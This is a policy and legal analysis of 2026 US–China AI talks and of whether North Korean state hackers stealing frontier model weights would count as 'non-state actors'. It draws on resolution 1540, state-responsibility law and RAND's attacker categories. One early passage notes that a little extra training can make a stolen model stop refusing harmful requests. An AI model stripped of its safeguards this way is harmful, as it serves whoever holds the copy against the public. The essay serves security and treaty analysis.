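# North Korea and the wording of agreements against AI model theft

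## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

An advanced AI system is a computer file, and whoever copies the file can run the system without the company that made it. In 2026 the United States and China, where the leading developers are, opened official talks on AI. According to an early account of those talks, one aim was to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. North Korea doesn't fit that description well, because it is a state and its own intelligence service does the hacking. It is also an ally of China. Whether an agreement could cover a North Korean theft depends on the wording the two governments choose, and they have published very little of it so far.

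### What a thief would take

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. These numbers start out arbitrary. The developer feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words and months on many thousands of chips, the numbers encode whatever the model can do. Running the finished model is much simpler. A program turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and picks a likely next word. Anyone with the weights, some fairly standard software and enough chips can do this without the developer's help.

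A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to load it. Serving thousands of users or training a successor would take far more hardware, which would limit a country that has trouble buying chips. But a thief with one server could still run the model without the expense of training it.

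Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time, and police who seize one drive cannot show that it held the only copy. A developer that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's machine. The new holder can also train the copy further, and researchers have shown many times that a little extra training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. An agreement can try to prevent the theft or slow the spread of copies afterwards.

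Weight theft means copying model weights without the permission of the developer that holds them. It doesn't include downloading weights that a developer has published, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with many of theirs. Someone in Pyongyang who downloads one of these files may be breaking a licence or an export rule, but has not stolen anything, because the developer made the file available to anyone. Even a well-drafted rule against theft would not cover such downloads. It would also miss two ways of profiting from a model without copying its secret weights. One is to open an account and misuse it. The other is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

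### The remark of May 2026

The phrase "non-state" entered the public record during a summit in Beijing between US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. On 14 May, Reuters reporter David Lawder, covering a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wrote that the two delegations planned to agree on a protocol of good practice. Its purpose was to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. The wording is Lawder's paraphrase of Bessent, so it is a weak basis for a legal category.

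The verb also matters, because "exploiting" a model is much broader than stealing it. A criminal with a paid subscription can exploit a model without stealing it. Anthropic's model Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and Lawder reported that officials feared criminal or terrorist organisations would use it against markets and the financial system. The May account does not address the separate danger of a government's intelligence service copying the weights for itself.

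Bessent also did not present the protocol as a bargain between equals. He told the interviewer that he did not think there would be any AI discussions with China if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese negotiator would be very unlikely to describe it that way, so the May wording is best read as an American account of the talks' purpose.

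### Two texts for one dialogue

The work then went through trade officials. Over the summer, Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models (the most capable models of their day) and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Intellectual property is closer to the subject of theft than anything Bessent had described in May, although Washington has usually aimed its complaints on that subject at companies from China, the country it is negotiating with.

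On 20 September Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, has only one sentence on the AI discussions and gives no details. Four days later China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the people who opened this channel normally deal with tariffs, while other departments in both capitals would usually handle theft by a foreign intelligence service.

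Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI as item seven.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House and Chinese ministry passages on AI together, and they are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and add a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House said would occur "by November 2026" and the ministry "in November 2026". The White House also treated the dialogue as already established,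 while the ministry wrote that the two sides agreed to establish it.

The bigger difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. The American term may be only branding. But in a binding text, lawyers would have to ask whether SI means every AI model or only the strongest ones, because the answer would determine which files a rule against theft protects.

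Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the Americans had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign service would surely meet that threshold, but the threshold does not appear in the passages that the two governments published. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

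In his meeting with Trump on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two sides "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com. This is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the American phrase of May. Unlike that phrase, it describes an act without specifying who commits it, so it could cover states as well as gangs. It is unclear whether Xi meant to include states, and the phrase does not appear in the published list.

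Both governments then set limits on the dialogue. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked whether it would be enough for governing AI worldwide. He confirmed that China is willing to keep talking through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The report does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Stan quoted the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States does not want the talks to lead to the UN rule-making that China prefers.

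### November

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The aims were now to guard against "shared risks" and prevent misunderstanding. That report of the speech does not mention non-state actors. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported for Xinhua that Bessent also described the two countries as still setting up the dialogue. China's commerce ministry, however, had already counted a first session in September.

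A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not settle who would staff the channel, what qualified as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. In a theft, for example, an American company that finds an intruder in its network has to work out who it is, and may well suspect China first. Under Bessent's description in the same article, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. If an American model were stolen, Washington would have to tell its main competitor that a laboratory had lost its weights, which officials would probably be slow to do.

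Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails, but conceded that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

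The most definite claim came the next day from Treasury Secretary Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he describes an agreement that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general statement about human control but no such military commitment. Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the agreement would restrain how the two governments use their own systems without affecting who obtains a model.

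No public report is known of the dialogue round due in November, or of any result from it. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, EconoTimes noted, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions no session. Officials may have met quietly. The two governments may also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, which would fit Bessent's forecast that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year.

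### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did issue one joint text in Shenzhen on the same day, and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives it in full. None of its four short points mentions AI, but two are relevant to any later rule about theft by a state.

The three countries promise a dialogue on "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" in the fourth point. The leaders did not name North Korea, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and is an obvious subject for such a dialogue. They recognise state consent and "respect for immunities of State officials" as paramount in the third point, and warn the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction. The background is the court's arrest warrant for Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine. But the sentence about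 immunity is general, so a government whose hackers are its own officers could quote it against any plan to enforce an AI agreement by putting them on trial.

The declaration is evidence of what the three leaders were comfortable signing, but it creates no legal duty regarding AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic and reported Putin's comment that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

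### What the texts leave out

The phrase "non-state actor" does not appear in the Chinese list of September or the three-power declaration. Neither document mentions model weights, their theft or North Korea, and nor do the sentences in which the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. A definition would have to come from elsewhere, most naturally from Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which defines a non-state actor as a person or group not acting under a state's lawful authority.

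Washington and Beijing have named another third country, so their silence about North Korea does not come from a habit of never doing so. In item three of the September list, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it, the two presidents agree that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The same sentence says that "no country or institution" may impose tolls on international waterways. On AI, the two governments have so far neither named a particular state nor prohibited an act by everyone.

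### North Korea

North Korea joined the United Nations in 1991 and has been under UN sanctions since 2006. It has no diplomatic relations with Washington and has been allied with China by treaty since 1961. Its best-known hacking units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence service. The US Justice Department named the bureau in 2021 when it announced charges against three North Korean programmers over thefts from banks and cryptocurrency companies. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Roughly three quarters came from a single break-in at the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The hackers got in through a supplier of the exchange's wallet software, and the same method could be used to steal a file from an AI developer.

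North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of any frontier model. The case for a rule that would cover the country is based on its hackers' thefts from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and on the guess that they would also want a model that was very expensive to train.

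## Whether North Korea's hackers count as non-state actors

If Treasury Secretary Bessent's "non-state bad actors" became a legal category, the definition of non-state actor in Security Council resolution 1540 would probably apply. Under that definition, a North Korean intelligence officer who steals model weights is almost certainly a state actor, so a rule about non-state actors would not cover the theft. It is less clear whether some of the people such officers employ are also state actors.

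### The definition in resolution 1540

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" while carrying out activities that the resolution covers.

The words "individual or entity" exclude almost nobody. They cover a lone hacker, a gang or an intelligence service, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) point out in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a briefing for the London institute Chatham House, that the words also cover an ordinary company. Any distinction between states and everyone else has to come from the rest of the sentence.

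"Lawful authority" is the difficult part, because the footnote doesn't say whose law decides. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst give the example of a company that transports chemical weapons without the government authorisation it needs, which suggests that the relevant law is that of the state that grants or refuses permission. On this reading, an intelligence officer has lawful authority if the officer's own government properly ordered the job, even if the job is a crime in the country where the victim is, as espionage nearly always is. If breaking the victim's law removed lawful authority, nearly every foreign spy would be a non-state actor, including American and Chinese ones.

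The definition applies to a particular activity, so the same person can be a non-state actor in one activity but not in another. An army chemist has the state's authority when making nerve agent under orders, but not when selling a flask of it privately.

"Any State" means that authority from one state is enough. The text does not require that state to belong to a particular treaty, have good relations with other states or be free of sanctions. An officer acting on orders from Pyongyang therefore does not need authority from any other state.

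The Council limited the footnote to "the purpose of this resolution only", so an AI agreement would have to copy the words and apply them to a new activity. Resolution 1540 might already apply to some models through its paragraph 3, which requires states to control "related materials", including technology on national control lists that could be used to design the banned weapons. The United States put certain unpublished model weights on its export control list in January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. If a government listed a model that could help design a biological weapon, there would be a decent argument that paragraph 3 obliges it to keep the weights secure. Unlike the bans in paragraphs 1 and 2, this duty is not limited to non-state actors, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note, so a state has to guard the items against anyone who might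 want them.

The Council wrote those bans for terrorists and smugglers because treaties already dealt with governments. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that other international instruments mostly govern what states do. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons bind the governments that join them, and there was no good way to stop a private group that wanted a bomb. This became urgent in 2003 and 2004 because Al-Qaeda had shown interest in such weapons and investigators exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold uranium enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution's preamble gives the terrorists on existing UN lists as examples of non-state actors and treats trafficking as a separate danger. The UN's page adds that "non-state actor" is deliberately broader than "terrorist".

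Khan was hard to classify as a non-state actor because he had run a state laboratory. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, thought it unclear whether the resolution could have been used against his network, which seemed tied to a Pakistani state that had blurred the lines of authority so that it could deny involvement. A government that runs hackers can do the same. The bans on non-state actors also did not apply to Khan's customers, which were governments, including North Korea's.

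### When a theft is the state's own act

A separate body of law governs when a person's act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat the main rules on attribution as customary law that binds every state. Attribution means using evidence and law to decide which person or state is responsible for an act. Under these rules, the answer differs among four people who might bring a stolen model to Pyongyang.

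An **intelligence officer** is the easiest of the four cases. Under article 4, any act of a state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or the officer's rank. The Reconnaissance General Bureau is part of North Korea's military, so if one of its officers breaks into an AI developer while on duty, the break-in is an act of North Korea. Article 7 gives the same result if the officer exceeds orders while acting in an official capacity. An officer following orders also has the state's authority in the sense of resolution 1540.

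North Korea has sent thousands of programmers abroad, many of them to China and Russia, to take remote jobs with foreign companies under borrowed or stolen identities. In December 2024 the US Justice Department charged fourteen North Koreans over two such operations. Prosecutors alleged that managers ordered workers to earn at least $10,000 a month, and that some workers stole source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. A worker hired this way by an AI developer could try to copy its model weights.

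If the worker holds a post in a ministry or the army, article 4 applies again. But many workers are employed by trading companies. Article 5 covers a body outside the government that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. Selling software is not an exercise of governmental authority, so article 5 would apply only if North Korean law had given the company a governmental task such as collecting intelligence.

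That leaves article 8, under which a person acts for a state when following its instructions, or when under its direction or control, in carrying out the particular conduct. The International Court of Justice read this strictly in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. It held that financing, training and arming the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which those abuses took place. An order to earn $10,000 a month would not meet that standard for the theft of model weights. In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the court also said that people who depend completely on a state can count as its organs, though only in exceptional circumstances. A worker whose passport, wages and family are all controlled by the government may come close. The worker is therefore probably a state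 actor, but this is open to dispute. Using a false name makes no legal difference (intelligence officers routinely use cover), although it makes the facts harder to prove.

North Korea also relies on foreigners. In 2021 a US court sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American, to more than eleven years in prison for laundering stolen money, including the proceeds of a bank theft by North Korean hackers. If the Reconnaissance General Bureau paid someone like him to obtain a model, and its instructions covered the theft, the theft would be North Korea's act under article 8, whatever the person's nationality.

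One could reasonably argue that the same broker is a non-state actor under Resolution 1540, even though North Korea is responsible for what the broker did. Being on a government's payroll for one job is not obviously the same as having its lawful authority. The broker is subject to Canadian law, which forbids the work, and North Korea has no power to authorize crimes in Toronto. If so, a rule about non-state actors would cover the broker but not the broker's North Korean employer.

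If a criminal steals a model without any instruction from Pyongyang and only later sells it to North Korea, the theft is not North Korea's act and the thief is a non-state actor. Under article 11, a state can take on responsibility afterwards if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran did this after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders publicly endorsed the occupation and kept it going. Secretly paying for a stolen file is very different, and North Korea usually denies any part in hacking. The purchase would still be an act of state officials, so a rule against non-state actors would require governments to stop the seller, but North Korea would not break it by buying.

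These rules give American investigators a strange incentive, because the United States would have a stronger claim to Chinese cooperation if it had less proof that the hackers worked for the North Korean state. The US charges of 2021 tied three programmers to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Under an agreement limited to non-state actors, that evidence would be a reason not to apply the agreement, so China could accept the whole indictment and still conclude that it owed no help.

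### The argument for stretching the term

There is a serious argument for treating even the intelligence officer as a non-state actor. It depends on the word "lawful", and goes like this:

1. Decisions that the Security Council takes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member, including North Korea.
2. The Council has used that power to order North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.
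3. North Korea's hackers steal in order to pay for those weapons or improve them.
4. A government cannot give lawful authority for work that the Council has forbidden it to do.
5. The hackers therefore act without the lawful authority of any state, and are non-state actors.

The claims about the Council's powers and its orders to North Korea are correct. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst add that such decisions override a state's other international obligations, so North Korea could not cite another treaty to avoid complying.

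The claim about the hackers' purpose is only partly true. The UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions until 2024 reported one government's estimate that cyber theft paid for about 40 percent of North Korea's weapons programmes. It is reasonable to assume that much of the stolen cryptocurrency funds the government's priorities. But a stolen model has many uses besides weapons development, including fraud, translation, factory automation and finding weaknesses in software. If the argument depends on the purpose of the theft, it covers only some thefts, and a company that has just discovered an intruder will not know whether the theft is one of them.

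The bigger problem is the idea that an illegal order carries no lawful authority. Governments regularly order officials to do things that international law forbids, and the law of state responsibility exists to hold those governments accountable. If officials who followed illegal orders were not acting for the state, a state could hardly ever break international law.

A defender of the argument can answer that resolution 1540 is a different text with a different purpose, and that "lawful" must add something to "authority" or the drafters would have left it out. This is a fair point, but "lawful" adds something even without the stretched meaning. It excludes the general who sells from the arsenal for private gain and the official who signs an export permit for a bribe, since both have some authority but use it unlawfully. The Khan affair had just shown why such people mattered.

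The drafting history also counts against the argument. According to Datan, President George W. Bush's speech of February 2004, which repeated the American call for the resolution, discussed Iraq, Iran and North Korea before it turned to Khan's network. The sponsors plainly had North Korea in mind, and still chose a category that excludes governments. During the Council's open debate that April, the British representative assured members that the draft did not authorise enforcement against states, or against non-state actors on another country's territory. This assurance makes little sense unless states and non-state actors are different groups.

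Drafts of the resolution from December 2003 called on states to stop suspicious shipments and "if necessary interdict" them, meaning seize them on the way. Datan reports that China was the last of the five permanent members to agree, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed. It would be surprising if China had objected to that word but silently accepted that an ally's officials were non-state actors. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, also voted for the resolution, although the Council had called on it in 1998 to stop developing nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that Pakistan thought it was putting its own weapons scientists in the same category as al-Qaeda.

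Beijing's public position has not changed since. The Chinese foreign ministry's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) describes the resolution's aim as keeping non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and warmly supports it. China has held four training courses on the resolution for officials from the region. A Chinese negotiator would probably accept the definition readily, on the understanding that it means what China has always taken it to mean. Washington also could not ask the committee that oversees the resolution to rule on whether North Korean hackers qualify as non-state actors, because, according to the United Nations, it is not a sanctions committee and does not investigate violations.

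The stretched reading would also set a precedent that neither Washington nor Beijing should want, because it would apply to any other state that the Security Council had ordered to stop a programme. Since September 2025 Western governments have maintained that the Council's old resolutions against Iran's nuclear programme are back in force, while China and Russia disagree. Washington would therefore classify staff of Iran's atomic energy organisation as non-state actors, while Beijing would still regard them as state officials. Some governments would apply the label to any foreign operation they considered illegal. Washington and Beijing regularly accuse each other of illegal hacking, so each would have reason to worry about how the other used the label.

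Supporters of the argument tend to miss another drawback. A state is not automatically responsible for what non-state actors do, so if the United States insisted that officers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau were acting without the state's authority, it would give North Korea its favourite defence. A lawyer can say that "non-state actor" means one thing in an AI agreement and another in a claim for damages, but it would still be awkward to accuse North Korea of a theft while describing the thieves as private persons.

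### Washington's refusal to recognise North Korea

Another argument for calling North Korea's hackers non-state actors is that the United States has never formally recognised North Korea, so American officials could perhaps treat the hackers as agents of no state.

Under the usual view in international law, North Korea is a state even though the United States does not recognise it, so hackers working for its government are state actors. A state needs a population, a territory and an effective government that can deal with other states. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, to which the United States is a party, expressly provides that a state's existence does not depend on recognition by other states. North Korea is also a member of the United Nations, which only states can join. American courts treat it as a state when someone sues it. In 2018 a federal judge ordered it to pay about $501 million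 to the family of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died after being held there, under a statute that applies to "foreign states". China has recognised North Korea since 1949, so the words "any State" in an agreement with China could hardly depend on American recognition alone.

Washington also has a good reason not to argue that officials of an unrecognised state are non-state actors. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Beijing regards it as a Chinese province. Beijing could therefore apply the same rule to Taiwan's intelligence officers and demand American help against them.

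### The same line in AI security standards

People who protect AI models also divide attackers into states and everyone else, but they do it to decide how strong the defences must be. The best-known scheme is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts. The report sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" and defines a security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same categories for the theft of research ideas.

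| Category | Comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups with a low-priority target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
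| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | One year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Several years, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The boundary between OC3 and OC4 is roughly the boundary between non-state and state attackers. An OC4 operation has advantages that money alone cannot easily buy, such as legal cover at home and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates in its introduction that about a dozen of its 38 attack methods are likely beyond non-state actors but within reach of states, though its detailed chapter puts the number at eight. By either count, a developer that has prepared only for criminals lacks some defences it would need against a government.

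RAND, however, defines its categories by people, time and money, not by legal status. The kinds of actor it names are only examples, and the definition takes precedence over them. A criminal syndicate with enough skill and money would belong in a higher category, and a poor country's intelligence service in a lower one.

On that scale, a planned break-in by the Reconnaissance General Bureau belongs in OC4. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The estimate comes from a defector's 2015 interview with the BBC, so it is old and not very reliable, but even the upper figure is less than the budget RAND allows for a single OC5 operation. A North Korean IT worker on a developer's staff, however, is an insider, and RAND puts insiders, whose access makes up for their lack of money, in OC3 with criminal gangs. The same government therefore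 appears in two categories, depending on whether its people break in through the network or get hired. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were particularly concerned about the human route, and rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level, at least where the aim is to learn a developer's ideas.

Developers have often defined their security levels by the attacker as well. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to a model in May 2025, was aimed at criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, insiders whom a state has compromised, and roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. The standard would therefore cover a North Korean phishing campaign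 against thousands of companies, but not an operation designed to steal Anthropic's weights or an IT worker whom Pyongyang had placed in the company. Anthropic described some groups with state backing as non-state, but an international lawyer might well attribute such a group's acts to the state behind it, so engineers and lawyers can use "non-state" for different people without noticing. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework avoids some of this ambiguity by recommending protection in terms of RAND's levels.

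The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to specify which threat actors their security is meant to withstand. The list must include external non-state threats, insiders and any other threat actors the company expects. A North Korean IT worker hired under a false name is an insider, so every signatory has to consider that case. The Reconnaissance General Bureau has to be listed only if the company expects it to be a threat, so a developer that wanted to save money could leave it out by arguing that North Korea was unlikely to target the company.

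For a security team, the difference between state and non-state hackers is only a matter of degree, because defences against a state also work against a gang. But an international rule that covered only one of these groups would leave governments with no duty regarding the other.

### What Chinese and American experts mean by "non-state"

People who have thought closely about a US–China agreement on this subject use "non-state actor" in its ordinary sense. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and members of both delegations wrote a set of essays on non-state misuse. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* lists individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups". Zheng Lefeng's reply to Chan lists hackers, terrorists and criminal organisations. Neither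 list includes North Korea.

Zheng also explains that the two sides prefer this category because they have the same reasons to fear criminals and terrorists, and because neither has to accept limits on its own AI development. Zheng once describes the goal as preventing "third-party misuse", which could include misuse by a third country, but then limits it to keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. If a rule mentioned hostile governments, the two sides would have to settle which governments it meant, and the agreement would be much less attractive.

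Qi Haotian, in another reply to Chan, warns that "state and non-state domains are not insulated from one another". Qi is writing more about technology than spies. Models, data, skilled people and cloud services cross borders, and companies and individual developers stand between state regulation and private use. Qi concludes that promises between governments are not enough and that industry and research institutions have to be involved. That is sensible advice for dealing with the foreign broker and the IT worker, since a cloud provider or an employer may notice them before any government does. But it does not support calling an intelligence officer a non-state actor. If the two domains overlap, a rule that covers only one of them will have gaps, and redefining the term is a poor way to close them.

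Chan proposes an emergency channel partly because a non-state attacker might disguise an attack as another country's. North Korea has the opposite motive, since it benefits when its operations look like ordinary crime. In the first days after a theft, neither government would know which of these had happened. If the channel were only for non-state incidents, officials would have to identify the thief before they knew whether to use it.

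### A specimen non-state clause

The clause below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It uses the definition of "non-state actor" from resolution 1540, because China and the United States both voted for that wording, and applies it to the theft of model weights instead of weapons. The clause excludes models that a developer has published.

> **Illustrative non-state clause.** Each Party shall take effective measures to prevent non-State actors from copying, acquiring, holding or transferring the unpublished weights of an AI model without the permission of the developer that holds them. A "non-State actor" is an individual or entity that does any of these things while not acting under the lawful authority of any State.

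## What "terrorist" and "rogue state" mean in law

Neither "terrorist" nor "rogue state" would work in an agreement with China. American negotiators might try these labels for North Korea because a clause limited to non-state actors would miss an officer of its Reconnaissance General Bureau. The United States already lists North Korea as a state sponsor of terrorism, and American officials have called it a rogue state for three decades. But terrorism has a reasonably clear core meaning in international law, and stealing a file falls outside it. "Rogue state" has no legal definition, and the US lists that come closest to one either include China or depend on decisions that Washington makes alone.

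### Terrorism at the United Nations

The UN has no comprehensive definition of terrorism. Since 1963 its members have instead agreed treaties on particular acts, such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. India proposed a general convention in 1996, and governments are still arguing about it. They disagree, for example, about how far it should apply to soldiers and whether it should cover people who fight a foreign occupation. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Muslim nations had held up a definition by demanding an exemption for "freedom fighters".

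The nearest thing to an agreed description is in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1566 (2004)*, which followed the massacre at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Acts Unanimously to Adopt Resolution Strongly Condemning Terrorism* (2004), so both China and the United States supported it. Paragraph 3 describes acts with three features:

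1. Someone commits a crime intending to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages.
2. The purpose is to spread terror, to intimidate a population, or to force a government or international organisation to do something or hold back from it.
3. The act is already an offence under one of the international conventions on terrorism.

Lawyers usually read the paragraph as covering only acts that have all three. It also falls short of a definition. In it, the Council "recalls" that no political, religious or similar motive can justify such acts. Two paragraphs later, the Council asks governments to finish the general convention, which would still have to define the term.

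Stealing model weights for money or technology has none of the three features. Copying a file doesn't injure anyone or take hostages. A thief who wants to use or sell a model usually wants the theft to go unnoticed, not to frighten the public. No terrorism convention makes copying data an offence.

Some thefts would come closer to terrorism in the legal sense. If North Korea stole a model that could help design a dangerous virus and threatened to publish the model unless the United States lifted sanctions, it would be trying to coerce a government. But this would not be hostage-taking, because a hostage must be a person, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the blackmailer intended to kill or injure people.

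A thief might also pass the model to a group planning a massacre. A model supplied as a tool for an attack would probably not count as "funds" under the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. The convention defines "funds" as assets of every kind, including intangible ones, but the International Court of Justice read the word more narrowly in January 2024, in Ukraine's case against Russia. It held that "funds" means resources provided for their monetary value, and does not include the means of committing an attack, such as weapons or training camps. The convention would cover cash from selling a stolen model if the person providing it knew that it would pay for terrorism. In either case, the terrorist offence would be something done after the theft.

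### The exclusion of armed forces

Two of the conventions also have an explicit exception for soldiers. The Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997 does not apply to what armed forces do during an armed conflict when the laws of war govern those actions. It also does not apply to the official duties of a state's military forces at other times, as far as other rules of international law govern those duties. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 repeats both exclusions. Each treaty defines military forces as forces that a state organises, trains and equips under its own law mainly for national defence or security, and people who support them under their formal command.

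The Reconnaissance General Bureau fits that description because it is a military service. The nuclear convention would be the natural model for a treaty on dangerous AI, because it is meant to keep a dangerous item out of the wrong hands. It criminalizes, among other things, possessing radioactive material with intent to kill and demanding such material with threats. If negotiators replaced "radioactive material" with "model weights" and kept the rest, North Korea could argue that its military hackers were exempt.

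An American lawyer could answer that the peacetime exclusion does not cover military hackers who steal from a company, because it applies only where other rules of international law govern the conduct, and there are few settled rules on peacetime espionage. Both treaties also make clear that the exclusions do not legalise anything. Still, these treaties are a poor starting point for a government that wants an agreement to cover North Korea's army, because their drafters deliberately excluded armies.

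The opening paragraph of resolution 1566 condemns terrorism "by whomsoever committed", and paragraph 3 does not limit its description to private persons. A North Korean officer who blew up an airliner could therefore fit that description, but a thief from the same service does not, mainly because of the nature of the act.

Domestic law in the United States and China gives the same result. A US statute that requires annual reports on terrorism defines it as "premeditated, politically motivated violence perpetrated against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or clandestine agents". Under this definition, a government's secret agents can be terrorists, but only if they use violence. China's 2015 counter-terrorism law is broader and mentions harm to property, but it still requires violence, destruction, intimidation or similar methods, used for a political, ideological or comparable aim.

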